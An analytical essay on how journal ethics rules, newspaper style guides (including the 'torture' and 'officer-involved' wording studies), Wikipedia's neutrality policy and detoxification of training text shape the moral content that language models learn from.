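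Rules were not enough to prevent publication either. The *American Journal of Transplantation* and *Transplantation* both prohibit research on organs from prisoners, yet both published papers that Rogers and colleagues identified, though some of those papers may be older than the rules. An editor could have enforced such a rule simply by asking every author for the source of the organs and rejecting any paper without a satisfactory answer, which is roughly what Rogers and Robertson recommend.

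### Good conduct and good values are different things

If journals had enforced all of these rules perfectly, they would have published far fewer papers based on organs taken without consent. That would have been an important moral achievement, but it would have changed little about the values expressed in the remaining papers.

In an invented example, a transplant study reports, "One-year survival was 84% among the 120 recipients." The sentence would be the same whether every donor had signed a consent form or been shot by the state, and a language model trained on it would learn the same thing. In the second case, the wrong is in how people obtained the data, which no person or model could detect from the words. Conversely, a researcher could obtain proper consent from everyone in a study and then write in the discussion that people with a certain disability are a waste of public money.

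Ethics approval can therefore make a collection of papers look morally safer than it is. A dataset builder who kept only papers reporting approval would still keep hundreds that never mentioned donors' consent. Excluding retracted papers would not help much, since journals have retracted few of them. There may still be good reasons to exclude research based on terrible acts, such as respect for the victims, but it isn't obvious that excluding it would improve a model's values.

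If hundreds of papers describe transplants and hardly any mention whether the donor agreed, a reader may conclude that consent is a minor detail. Rogers and Robertson similarly suggest that researchers may take such papers as a sign that they can ignore the rules. This concern has some force, but the reader's conclusion comes from a pattern across many papers, and a reviewer sees one paper at a time. Readers would also stop drawing that conclusion if each paper included a sentence about consent, true or not, so the 19 doubtful denials would count as better texts than papers that don't mention it.

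### A policy on content

A few journals have tried to judge what a paper expresses as well as how researchers produced it. The best-known attempt is guidance that *Nature Human Behaviour* announced in an August 2022 editorial, *Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans*. It concerns the harm that publishing a study may do to groups of people who took no part in it.

The editors start from the rules that protect research participants, which nearly all researchers accept. Those rules exist partly because of studies such as the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, which Horizons' *More ethics in human research* gives as an example of the psychological risks. Stavroula Kousta, the journal's chief editor, argued that the same principles of benefit and harm should cover all research about humans. A paper that stigmatises a group, for instance, may give others an excuse to deny its members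 their rights. Her employer, Springer Nature, begins its *Editorial Principles and Guidance* by saying that researchers should be free to pursue and communicate ideas without fear of censorship, but adds that they must avoid preventable harms.

Kousta openly acknowledged that this differs from ordinary peer review. In a post quoted in BioEdge's *Is politics invading a leading science journal?*, she disagreed with people who want editors to judge such research only on its "scientific soundness and merit".

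An essay in Quillette (2022) accepted that ethics should limit what scientists do to participants, but rejected extending those limits to protect everyone else. The transplant papers show that this distinction is not enough, because the donors were not participants, yet few people would say that journals should ignore how they were treated. A better version of the objection is that somebody wronged the donors to produce the data, whereas a stigmatised group suffers only if readers later use a finding against it. Editors can investigate the first kind of harm by asking for documents, but to assess the second they have to predict what readers will do.

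The guidance also uses vague terms. It covers content that undermines, or "could reasonably be perceived to undermine", the rights and dignity of a group. The Conversation's *New ethics guidance for top science journals* raises the worry that almost anything can be framed as a right, a harm or an insult to dignity, so groups with a vested interest could demand that journals correct or retract findings they dislike. If a study found that schools run by a religious community teach mathematics badly, the community's leaders could call this an attack on its dignity, even though the finding might greatly benefit the pupils.

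In *It Is Bad To Alter Or Retract Published Research* (2022), the journalist Jesse Singal complained mainly that the editorial gives journals new grounds for rejecting or retracting papers that contain no factual errors. He thought some of its advice harmless, such as telling authors to define human groups in as much detail as their study allows. *Nature* (2022), a hostile post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, includes the reaction of a colleague who argued for publishing by quoting the physicist Enrico Fermi, who held that ignorance is never better than knowledge.

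Fermi's principle is a strong reason to publish findings, but a weaker reason to leave an author's moral judgements unedited. For example, two papers might both report that tuberculosis is three times as common in one immigrant group as in the general population. The first might recommend opening a clinic in the district where most of the group lives, and the second might call the group a source of contamination and recommend deporting its members. An editor could make the second author delete "contamination" and the call for deportation without withholding the knowledge Fermi had in mind, but rejecting both papers because the figure might encourage prejudice would withhold it.

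A journal can use a policy of this kind narrowly to address moral content that ordinary peer review can miss, but broad use suppresses accurate information, including information that might help the group concerned. Finding out which use is more common would require the journal's rejection letters, which journals seldom publish.

Although they disagree, Kousta and Singal both assume that a paper can pass peer review on its scientific merits and still express something many people would condemn, as racial science in respectable journals once did. Kousta would not need a separate rule if requiring scientific soundness kept out all harmful content, and Singal would have nothing to defend if every objectionable paper contained a factual error.

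## House style and the word "torture"

Most newspapers have a style guide that sets out their house style, the rules for how their writers should use language. Many American newsrooms base theirs on the *AP Stylebook*, from the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies articles to other outlets. Fact-checking and peer review mostly don't change an author's moral vocabulary, but a single style rule can change it in every article a newspaper prints.

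### Commas and charged words

Much of a style guide concerns form, such as spelling, capital letters and punctuation. The AP generally leaves out the comma before "and" in a list, but Poynter (2023) notes that the AP includes it where readers might otherwise misunderstand. In "The strippers, JFK and Stalin", for example, the missing comma could suggest that the two leaders were the strippers. A rule about form can therefore affect a sentence's factual meaning, but it seldom affects a moral judgement.

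Other rules cover what writers call people and their actions. According to the Gateway Journalism Review, the AP's guidance on criminal justice forbids "felon" and "convict" as nouns. A textbook from NC State University accepts "anti-abortion" and "abortion-rights" but allows "pro-life" and "pro-choice" only in quotations.

A style rule affects moral content if applying it to a sentence might lead a reader who believes all the same facts to think better or worse of somebody. Replacing "a convicted felon" with "a man with a felony conviction" might do this, but adding a comma to a list of ice cream flavours doesn't. The rules that affect moral content often concern thick terms, which both describe and evaluate, and the best-documented example is "torture".

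### Counting the word

Waterboarding makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning, for example by pouring water over a cloth that covers his face. *Torture at Times* (Desai, Pineda and colleagues, 2010), a paper by Harvard students, examined how the four US newspapers with the highest circulation had described the practice over more than a century. The students searched for "waterboarding" and older names such as "water cure", got 14,589 results, many of them irrelevant, and kept 668 articles.

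The students then recorded how each article characterised waterboarding in the newspaper's own voice:

- **Torture.** The article called it torture, or implied this by grouping it with other practices that it called torture.
- **Negative treatment.** It used a word that necessarily condemns, such as "inhuman" or "abusive".
- **Softer treatment.** It used a word such as "harsh", "aggressive" or "controversial".
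- **No treatment.** It only named the practice or described it drily.

If an article used several such words, the most severe one counted. The students separately recorded whether the article quoted someone else calling it torture. To test the coding, an independent researcher recoded 35 of the articles and agreed with the original coder at least 83% of the time in every category.

These are the results for news articles in the two newspapers with the longest record:

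| Newspaper | Period | Called it torture or implied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *New York Times* | 1901–1925 | 10 of 84 (12%) |
| | 1931–1999 | 44 of 54 (81.5%) |
| | 2002–2008 | 2 of 143 (1.4%) |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 1901–early May 1902 | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| | Late May 1902–1917 | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| | 1935–2001 | 26 of 27 (96%) |
| | 2006–2008 | 3 of 63 (5%) |

The fall after 2001 is far too large for coding errors to explain. The softer words largely replaced "torture". The *New York Times* used none of them in its 54 articles from 1931 to 1999, but relied on them in 65 of the 143 from 2002 to 2008, usually "harsh".

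The newspapers also described waterboarding differently depending on which country was responsible. The *New York Times* called it torture or implied that it was in 28 of 33 articles (85%) when another country was responsible, and in 16 of 208 (8%) when the United States was. The figures for the *Los Angeles Times* were 21 of 23 (91%) and 9 of 79 (11%).

This was probably in part a double standard, but the difference between countries is partly a difference between periods. Of the 208 articles about American waterboarding, 133 concerned the war on terror, and many of the others date from the American war in the Philippines at the start of the 20th century. The *New York Times* seldom used the word "torture" in either period. Between 1931 and 1999 it sometimes did use the word for American waterboarding (at least five times, going by the study's totals), as in a 1983 report about former inmates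 of a Texas jail.

So the newspaper may have avoided the word because the people responsible were American, or because politicians were arguing about whether to use it. These explanations are hard to separate, since an American government can start an argument in American newspapers about what to call its conduct much more easily than a foreign one can.

### Did dropping the word take a side?

The editors defended their choice as neutral. iMediaEthics' *Study Finds 4 Biggest U.S. newspapers no longer calling Waterboarding Torture* reports that Bill Keller, then executive editor of the *New York Times*, called the study "somewhat misleading and tendentious". He said that using the word "torture" would have meant taking sides in a political dispute, because defenders of waterboarding denied that it was torture. The newspaper instead described the practice vividly and pointed out that it was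 denounced as torture by human rights advocates and in international covenants. An editor at the *Washington Post* gave a similar reason. Scott Kraft of the *Los Angeles Times* had told WNYC Studios in 2007 that "torture" had become a politically charged word and was itself the subject of the articles.

This is a reasonable defence up to a point. Reporters write "the alleged murderer" before a trial for a similar reason. The 1.4% figure also excludes much of what readers saw. Of the 66 news articles in which the *New York Times* used a softer word, 30 also quoted somebody who called waterboarding torture. About half of the newspaper's opinion pieces after 2002 called waterboarding torture or implied that it was, a point the newspaper made in its reply to the study, according to Adweek's *NYT Fires Back Over Harvard Newspaper-Waterboarding Study*.

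Desai also confirmed in an interview with WNYC Studios that the students had coded a plain description of the procedure as "no treatment", although a reader might find such a description more damning than any adjective.

One of Keller's claims does not fit the data. He said that the newspaper usually called the practice "brutal", which the students would have coded as negative treatment. But they coded 108 of the 143 articles from 2002 to 2008 as torture, softer treatment or no treatment. That leaves at most 35 in which the newspaper could have called waterboarding "brutal" in its own voice, compared with 53 in which it used "harsh". (Keller was speaking in 2010, and the practice may have changed by then.)

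Desai and colleagues replied to the argument from neutrality by pointing to the newspapers' past use of the word. They argued that a newspaper that suddenly drops a word after using it for decades implies that the word was wrong, which "can hardly be termed neutral". Greg Sargent of the *Washington Post* said more bluntly that avoiding the word meant taking the Bush administration's side.

I find this reply convincing, although the students overstate how long the consensus lasted. They write of almost a century, but their own table for the *New York Times* shows about seventy years. Past usage doesn't prove that a word is correct, but they also had legal evidence. In 1947 an American military commission sentenced Masatoshi Sawamura to 30 years' hard labour for crimes that included the water torture of American prisoners.

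The choice of word mattered so much because the administration denied that waterboarding was torture, rather than openly defending torture. Sargent noted that it also relied on this denial to argue that waterboarding was legal under international law. Both sides accepted that torture was forbidden, so most of the moral argument depended on whether the word applied.

Suppose one article says that interrogators "used a harsh technique, pouring water over a cloth on the prisoner's face", and another says that they "tortured the prisoner by pouring water over a cloth on his face". A fact-checker could confirm the water, the cloth and the prisoner in both. The second article also says that the interrogators did something gravely wrong, while the first is consistent with the view that they were only being strict.

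### The rule changes in 2014

In August 2014 Dean Baquet, by then executive editor, announced that the *New York Times* would use "torture" for "incidents in which we know for sure that interrogators inflicted pain on a prisoner" to get information. PressThink's *Wrong side of your Orwell, mister editor* (2014) quotes his explanation that the word had a specialised legal meaning as well as an ordinary one, and that the Justice Department had insisted the CIA's methods did not meet the legal definition. But the department had since made clear that it would not prosecute anyone over the programme. Democracy Now!'s *New York Times to End Avoidance of Word Torture* reports that Baquet also thought the debate was now less about legal terms than about whether the methods had worked.

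By then the word was also much less risky to print. Verdict's *The Reclamation of Torture* (2014) reports that a court had recently used the word in a case that two prisoners brought, and that President Obama had said, "We tortured some folks."

Critics welcomed the new rule but not the reasons for it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2014) quoted the writer Jon Schwarz, who suggested that the newspaper's refusal to say "torture" had helped the government avoid prosecuting anyone, and that the lack of prosecutions then allowed the newspaper to use the word. He gave no evidence that the newspaper's vocabulary influenced any prosecutor.

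Jay Rosen, who writes PressThink, had a more plausible explanation. He thinks the newspaper wanted to avoid stating on its own authority that something was torture. It had allowed the word in editorials, reviews and quotations all along, so it can't have been trying to keep the idea from readers. A reader replied that Rosen was splitting hairs, since the articles he criticised had made it clear what interrogators did to prisoners, and one had "torture" in its headline.

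An editor who decides to print a thick term such as "torture" still has to decide where it applies. The international convention of 1984 defines torture as intentionally inflicting *severe* pain or suffering, and includes pain inflicted as punishment or to intimidate. The newspaper's new rule, as Baquet worded it, did not mention severity and covered only attempts to get information. Read literally, it would count twisting a prisoner's arm to get a name as torture, but not flogging him for trying to escape.

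More details of the interrogations had emerged since 2002, but Baquet's announcement did not depend on any new discovery about them. A reporter who might have called a particular interrogation "brutal" before the announcement could call it "torture" afterwards without learning anything new about it.

### "Officer-involved" shootings

The waterboarding study counted words and did not test their effect on readers. Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Officer-Involved*, ran such a test with a different subject, killings by the police. In March 2022 they gave 2,402 American adults a short news story about a real killing, with the names removed. The story opened with one of four randomly assigned headlines:

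| Version | Headline |
| --- | --- |
| Active | A police officer killed a 52-year-old man on Friday night. |
| Passive | A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer on Friday night. |
| No agent | A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting on Friday night. |
| Intransitive | A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting on Friday night. |

Four more sentences gave further details, and some participants also read that the man "was reportedly armed". Everyone then answered questions about the officer.

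The two "officer-involved" versions made people more lenient than the active version did. The share who held the officer morally responsible was 9 percentage points, or 13%, lower. Support for penalties from the police department fell by 7%, and support for legal penalties by 8%. The passive version, which still said that an officer killed the man, had no statistically significant effect on any of these answers.

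Reading that the man was reportedly armed also reduced the share who held the officer responsible by 9 points. The wording affected this judgement about as much as a fact that most people would consider highly relevant. The wording had less effect than the weapon on support for penalties, which fell by about a fifth when the weapon was mentioned.

All four headlines can be true of the same killing, but they give readers different information. The researchers asked participants to retell the story at the end, and analysed about half of the answers. Among those who had read the active version, 92% wrote explicitly that a police officer had shot or killed the man. The figure was almost the same for the "was killed in an officer-involved shooting" version, but 16 points lower for the "died" version.

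Some of the leniency after the "died" version may therefore come from readers who had not realised that the officer fired the shot. That explanation is less likely for the other "officer-involved" version, whose readers knew what had happened and still judged the officer less harshly. People answered within minutes of reading one story, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The effect on their wider views was small. When asked to divide a possible $100 donation between police reform and officers' well-being, they gave about $2.50 less to reform.

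Moreno-Medina and colleagues also analysed US television news from 2013 to 2019. They found passive or evasive wording in 36% of sentences about police killings and 29% of sentences about killings by civilians, counting only civilian cases with a known suspect. Much of that gap comes from passive sentences, which made little difference in the experiment. Wording that did not name who did the killing appeared in 27% and 25% of sentences, respectively. This second gap was larger in the opening sentences of stories, about 7 percentage points after the researchers controlled for other differences.

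The wording may often come from the police. In the 60 killings for which the researchers could compare television coverage with the police department's account, the coverage tended to be vaguer when the police account was. A style guide can discourage reporters from repeating such wording. The AP had listed "officer-involved shooting" as jargon in 2017, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In August 2020, the day after an officer in Kenosha, Wisconsin, shot Jacob Blake, it told reporters to avoid the phrase and ask who did the shooting. HuffPost's *Major Media Outlets Can't Stop Describing Police Violence As 'Officer-Involved' Incidents* quotes this advice. A reporter who follows it gives readers more facts and makes it clearer who was responsible.

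### Rules whose merit is disputed

In April 2013 the AP told its writers to stop using "illegal immigrant", a change that soon came under fire, as Clark (2013) reported in *AP Stylebook under Fire for Rejecting Term “Illegal Immigrant”*. Supporters of such a rule argue that an action can be illegal but a person cannot, and that the label reduces people to one offence. Opponents reply that it accurately describes somebody's legal position and that dropping it helps one political side. They have a point about the politics. Republicans tend to say "illegal immigrants" and Democrats "undocumented immigrants", according to the American Economic Association's *Does slanted language affect public opinion?*

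The economist Milena Djourelova used the ban to study how wording affects opinion outside an experiment. Some outlets print much more AP text than others, so the ban should have changed their language more. In a working paper, *Media persuasion through slanted language*, she found that articles mentioning "illegal immigrant" fell by 28% in outlets that relied on the AP, relative to the others. The published version, *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (2023), reports that people exposed to the ban through their local media became less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. The effect was stronger among moderates and in places with few immigrants, and did not extend to views on other issues.

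The ban changed what some readers wanted the government to do, though it did not correct any false claim about immigrants. Whether this was an improvement depends on one's view of restrictive immigration policies. Decent people disagree about those, so the rule counts as contested by the standard set out at the start of this reference.

The AP's advice does not always please the same side. It has also told reporters to avoid "assault weapon", which it considers a highly politicised term that describes little of how a gun works. A gun-rights magazine welcomed this in *AP Tells Reporters to Abandon the Term “Assault Weapon”* (America's 1st Freedom). Current Affairs' *How the AP Stylebook Warps Reality to Serve Power* attacks the guide from the left, but calls "illegal immigrant" xenophobic and welcomes its removal.

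A newsroom that banned every politically charged word would ban "illegal immigrant", "assault weapon" and "torture". Many readers would see the first two bans as fair-minded, but the same caution kept the *New York Times* from calling the CIA's methods torture for about twelve years. A language model trained on the paper's archive would be trained on articles that describe "torture" by foreign governments and "harsh" techniques by the American government, though the facts in those articles might all be correct. When people in the police experiment retold the story, they tended to repeat the sentence structure they had read, and a model trained to predict the next word would probably do the same.

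## Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Wikipedia's volunteer editors follow rules on charged words that resemble a newspaper's house style. These rules may affect language models more than any newspaper's do, because builders of quality filters often use Wikipedia as their example of good text. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* reports that the site has 65 million articles, and that the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports it, charges companies such as Google and Meta that use the articles heavily.

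Wikipedia's neutrality rules cover moral claims as well as factual ones, but they mostly concern who has published a judgement and how widely others share it. Editors can follow them without considering whether the judgement is right.

### What editors may write

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check any sentence in an article against a reliable published source. An editor who is sure that something is true still has to wait until such a source has published it. The threshold for including material used to be "verifiability, not truth". Some contributors thought this went too far, and argue in the essay *Verifiability, and truth* that material must also fit the known facts.

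The neutral point of view policy then governs how editors present the material. They may describe a dispute but not take part in it, so they must attribute opinions to the people who hold them. They should also avoid presenting an uncontested fact as merely someone's opinion. The policy's example of an opinion is that genocide is evil. An article should not state this, but it may report that a named person described genocide as the epitome of human evil.

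Under the principle of due weight, editors are supposed to cover views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, regardless of how popular those views are with the public or with editors. The policy paraphrases a 2003 message in which Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, said that a view held by an extremely small minority does not belong there, "regardless of whether it is true".

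Wikipedia's style manual lists "words to watch", including "cult", "racist", "terrorist" and "freedom fighter". None of them is forbidden, but editors should avoid such labels unless reliable sources widely use them, and should then say who uses them. The list also includes less obviously loaded words, such as "claimed". "Jim claimed he paid for the sandwich" suggests that he may not have, so "said" is safer.

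On the talk page for Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, one editor objected to the genocide example, complaining that genocide is evil, and not just because a named person says so. The editor wanted the encyclopedia to call it a crime against humanity. Wikipedia's article on genocide has used a compromise, describing genocide as "widely considered" the epitome of human evil.

### One sentence under the rules

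Suppose an editor adds this sentence about an invented event: "Governor Marr's soldiers murdered 60 striking miners at Harl in 1931, an unforgivable crime."

Two histories confirm the date, the soldiers and the number of deaths, so those details can stay. "Murdered" implies that the killings were unlawful, which the histories do not establish, so another editor changes it to "shot dead". What happens to "an unforgivable crime" depends on what reliable sources have published:

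| Judgements in reliable sources | What the article can contain |
| --- | --- |
| None | "Governor Marr's soldiers shot dead 60 striking miners at Harl in 1931." |
| One historian condemns the shootings | The same sentence, then: "The historian Ines Roth called the shootings an unforgivable crime." |
| Nearly all historians condemn them | The same sentence, then: "The shootings, known as the Harl massacre, are widely regarded as an atrocity." |

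"Massacre" is a judgement too, but editors can keep it if it is part of the usual name, as in the Boston Massacre. If 17 of 20 histories condemn the shootings, two defend them and one denies that they happened, editors give most of the space to the condemnation, a sentence or two to the defence, and probably nothing to the denial.

If Wikipedia had existed in 1932, when the only published accounts were newspaper reports praising the governor's firmness, an editor following the same rules would have written that the shootings were "widely regarded as necessary to restore order". The editor would have left out a miner's widow who called them murder, unless a newspaper had quoted her. The event and the rules would be the same as in the modern article, and only the published opinion would differ.

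### What editors change in practice

Editors usually leave a short note explaining each change. *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, 2013) used these notes to find 16,819 short edits meant to remove bias, from 7,464 articles that had been in neutrality disputes. It classified a sample of 100 of these edits.

In 57 of them, the problem was framing, meaning that the original wording openly favoured one side or added praise or blame. One editor changed "liberated" to "captured" in "Israeli forces liberated the eastern half of Jerusalem". Another changed "Colombian terrorist groups" to "Colombian paramilitary groups".

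The other 43 involved what the researchers call epistemological bias, where a word implicitly presents a claim as settled or casts doubt on it. For example, an editor changed a statement that the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly had "murdered three policemen" to say that he had "killed" them. "Murdered" implies that the killings were unlawful and premeditated.

These changes all weaken or remove a moral judgement but keep the basic event. Many other edits had nothing to do with morality. One, for example, replaced "fantastic reproductions" of an artist's work with "accurate reproductions". Recasens and colleagues did not count edits to moral judgements separately, so their percentages don't show how common those edits are.

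Neutral wording can also remove a fact that matters to a moral judgement. In one sentence about an engineer, "was coerced into accepting a plea bargain" became "accepted a plea bargain". If he really was coerced, the new sentence is still true but omits the main reason to object to how he was treated.

One edit instead made Wikipedia endorse a moral judgement. An article reported that a writer "clearly states" that slavery was a horrible and cruel practice, and an editor changed this to "points out". Unlike "states", "points out" implies that the claim is true. The researchers explain that such wording is neutral if the community accepts the claim without controversy. Editors can therefore make a moral judgement in Wikipedia's own voice when there is enough agreement on it.

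A list of forbidden words would be a poor substitute for these decisions. The researchers took 230 sentences in which an editor had changed a single word, and tested ways of finding that word. Using Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid, they found it in 10% of the sentences, and their program found it in 34%. When they asked ten online workers about each sentence, the most popular answer matched the editor's choice 37% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements about which word was biased.

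Pryzant and colleagues (2020), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, built a much larger collection of about 180,000 pairs of sentences from before and after such edits. They used it to train programs that rewrite biased sentences. In one pair, which described how a video game had borrowed from another, "pilfered" became "based on". The edit removed an accusation of theft and left open whether the designers had done anything wrong. A program trained on such pairs learns to remove such accusations without checking whether they are deserved.

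Readers may even prefer AI edits to human ones. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write, discusses research in which crowdworkers rated the AI edits more neutral and more fluent. The crowdworkers were not Wikipedia editors, who may make smaller changes partly out of courtesy to the original writer.

### Selection and emphasis

Editors who use neutral wording still have to decide what to write about. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School studied the political side of this choice in *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), which covers about 28,000 articles on US politics. They searched for phrases that one party's members of Congress use much more than the other's, such as "death tax", a Republican name for the estate tax.

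In Wikipedia's early years, its articles leaned towards the Democrats on average. The lean shrank over the following decade, mostly because newer articles leaned the other way. Existing articles tended to keep roughly their original slant, although the policy calls for balance within each article. Training on the whole encyclopedia would expose a model to both slants, but a person who looks up one subject may see only one slant.

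Greenstein and Zhu later compared nearly 4,000 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which relies on experts and professional editors. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), they report that Wikipedia's articles contained more partisan phrases and leaned further towards the Democrats. Much of the difference arose because Wikipedia's articles were longer, and it faded in articles that volunteers had revised very heavily.

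This is useful evidence about slant, but not about whether the articles' values are good. A score of zero means only that an article's vocabulary is balanced between two American parties, and both can be wrong. Subject matter also affects the score, since an article about border security will use the phrase "border security" whatever its writer thinks.

Emphasis can also convey an attitude without any loaded words. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (Wagner et al., 2015) found that biographies of women gave more prominence to family and relationships than biographies of men. It estimated that an English-language article about a woman was 4.4 times as likely to mention a divorce as one about a man. "She divorced in 1962" is verifiable and neutral in tone, but somebody who reads a thousand such biographies may conclude that marriage matters more in a woman's life than in a man's. Due weight would not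 necessarily correct this, because the newspapers and books that editors rely on may dwell on women's marriages too.

### The argument over reliable sources

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and wrote much of its original neutrality policy, thinks the choice of sources has made the present policy biased. In September 2025 he published nine proposals for reform. The fourth, *Revive the original neutrality policy*, contrasts the current rules with his January 2002 draft, under which an article could not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct".

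Sanger's main argument is that a text can be neutral only among a particular range of views. An encyclopedia of American politics can take the right to own a gun for granted and discuss only its limits, but the same article would look strange in an encyclopedia of British politics. Wikipedia sets its range by covering "significant" views from "reliable" sources. Sanger argues that editors apply both words in a way that favours an outlook he calls globalist, academic, secular and progressive. An article could then be fair to every view within the range and still be biased against those outside it.

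Many of his examples concern facts, such as whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The clearest moral example is an article about gangs who had raped teenage girls, which was titled "Grooming gang moral panic in the United Kingdom" for four months. "Moral panic" implies that the public is overreacting, so the title contained a judgement about how seriously to take the crimes. Editors renamed the article after press criticism.

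*Larry Sanger returns with "Nine Theses on Wikipedia"; WMF publishes transparency report* (HaeB and Bri, 2025) reports that Sanger also wants to abolish the lists of disapproved sources, which rule out Breitbart and treat the *New York Post* as generally unreliable. He would allow competing articles on the same subject, each written from a declared point of view.

Several editors replied in the comments. One argued that an encyclopedia should reflect the prevailing view of what is true at the time, and another that an article on evolution cannot give religious accounts the same weight as the scientific literature. The first editor agreed that Wikipedia is biased, but thought the bias was against organised labour and came from the corporations that own most of the media it cites. He and Sanger disagree about the direction of the bias, but both assume that Wikipedia takes on the outlook of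 its sources.

Sanger has a good point about the range of views, but his proposal has the same difficulty. He accepts that no encyclopedia can include every crank's views, so he also needs a way to decide which views count. He complains that editors favour some views regardless of how common they are among the general population. Giving more weight to popular opinion would make Wikipedia reflect the public's values more and academics' values less, without testing whether either set of values is sound.

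The dispute became more bitter on 22 June 2026, when editors banned Sanger indefinitely (Bandler, 2026, *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*). Sanger had proposed a group of editors to promote "intellectual diversity". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’* reports that the proposal itself did not break any rule. The editors' main objection was that he had told his 91,000 followers on X about the discussion in order to influence it. Sanger called the process a "kangaroo court". According to *Suosnivač Wikipedije dobio zabranu uređivanja članaka*, from the Croatian news site tportal, the Wikimedia Foundation replied that editors run Wikipedia and that the foundation makes no decisions about content.

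According to University of Technology Sydney's *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), the Foundation set up a working group in March 2025 to standardise neutrality policies across 342 language versions. *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) presents the group's short proposed standard to editors for discussion. Under the standard, articles should be impartial and should summarise "the information and points of view found in reliable sources", and editors cannot override this by vote. The standard is meant mainly for smaller Wikipedias, and English Wikipedia would not have to change anything, so the dependence on reliable sources that Sanger objects to would remain.

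### Few values, or borrowed ones?

Wikipedia's text may have little moral content of its own. This is plausible for contested questions such as abortion, where a careful article reports the debate and makes few moral judgements itself. Editors also remove a moral judgement when they replace "murdered" with "killed". Longpre and colleagues found that a model's output became slightly more toxic when they removed Wikipedia from its training text. That would also be consistent with Wikipedia having little moral content, since a text can be polite without taking a moral position.

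On questions where the sources agree, editors pass on the sources' judgement, as when they let a writer "point out" that slavery was cruel. They also pass on the sources' sense of what deserves attention, and choosing milder words doesn't prevent this. It is therefore more accurate to call Wikipedia's values borrowed. Borrowing from historians who condemn slavery gives a good result, but it also makes the encyclopedia's moral reliability depend heavily on that of its sources.

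Wikipedia's editors choose sources largely for their reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. They then give the moral views in those sources space in proportion to how prominent the views are. In effect, editors use factual reliability to decide whose moral views count. Builders make the same step from accuracy to values when they choose training text. A builder who trusts Wikipedia's values because its facts are good also relies on the assumption its editors already made about newspapers and books.

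Researchers could test how much the sources matter by taking 50 killings that the press in two countries with different languages judged differently, and asking readers to assess how the Wikipedias in those languages describe them. If both sets of editors had followed the rules and their articles still differed as much as the newspapers did, the values would be coming mainly from the sources. There is room for such work, since *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) finds that scholars have paid "surprisingly little" rigorous attention to the policy and how editors apply it.

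## Rewriting toxic sentences politely versus deleting them

A Wikipedia editor who changes "pilfered" to "based on" removes the charged word and keeps the rest of the sentence. People who build language models can do something similar by having another model reword offensive training text, or they can delete the text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tried both on the same text in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. Ideally, rewording changes only a sentence's tone, while deletion also removes its meaning. Comparing the two can therefore help show whether a model learns prejudice from rude wording or from what the sentences say.

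### Three versions of one corpus

BabyLMs are small language models trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. The text includes transcripts of adults talking to children, books, subtitles and Wikipedia articles. The model in this experiment takes about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, while BERT, an older Google model of similar design, takes more than 500. Both learn by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one.

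Although much of the text was meant for children, classifiers marked 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers checked 200 of them and agreed that the vast majority were toxic, containing slurs or very aggressive language.

They then trained the same kind of model on three altered versions of the text. For the first, they prompted Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, to reword the toxic sentences as lines that were "not toxic or hateful" but had the same meaning. They discarded the 0.42% of sentences that it could not detoxify. For the second, they deleted all the toxic sentences. For the third, they deleted the same number of harmless sentences, to see how much of any change came from having less text.

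The researchers measured bias with two collections of stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Each item pairs a stereotyped sentence with an anti-stereotyped version, such as one in which a nurse is "she" and one in which the nurse is "he". The score is the percentage of items where the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped version, so an unbiased model scores 50. They averaged the scores from the two collections. They also tested the models' grammar and basic knowledge of the world, listed in the table as "performance".

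| Change to the text | Measured bias | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic sentences reworded | Small fall | Slight gain |
| Toxic sentences deleted | Much larger fall | Slight loss |
| Harmless sentences deleted | No comparable fall | Similar slight loss |

Trhlik and colleagues plot these effects as curves without giving their size in numbers. They repeated an experiment on gender with several random starting points and got similar results each time, but they don't report doing this for the toxicity experiments. Some of the difference between rewording and deletion could therefore be due to chance.

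### Why rewording changed so little

The researchers call the fall in bias after rewording "surprisingly small" and suggest that Llama may have added its own style and biases to the text. This is plausible, since Llama generated the new wording and was trained on a great deal of human writing.

Another possibility is that the stereotypes were part of the sentences' meaning, which Llama was instructed to keep. Suppose Llama changes "Women drivers are bloody useless" to "Women are generally not very good at driving." The new sentence is polite but still links women with bad driving. Deleting the original would have removed the link.

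The gender experiment gives this explanation some support. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, so "she is a nurse" was paired with "he is a nurse". This clearly reduced measured bias, although it removed no rude words. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only a little. The tests therefore respond to which groups the text links with which traits, whatever its tone.

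Both explanations could be right. Having Llama reword an equal number of harmless sentences would be one way to tell them apart. If bias rose, the way Llama rewords text would be a likely cause. Trhlik and colleagues did not include this control.

Their control for deletion is also incomplete. Toxic sentences may mention women or ethnic minorities more often than harmless ones, so deleting toxic sentences may reduce bias partly because the model is trained on less text about these groups. A stricter control would delete harmless sentences that mention the same groups equally often.

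Among nine BabyLMs, those that performed better tended to have higher bias scores (a correlation of 0.83). Rewording toxic sentences slightly improved performance, so it may have reduced bias by more than the scores suggest.

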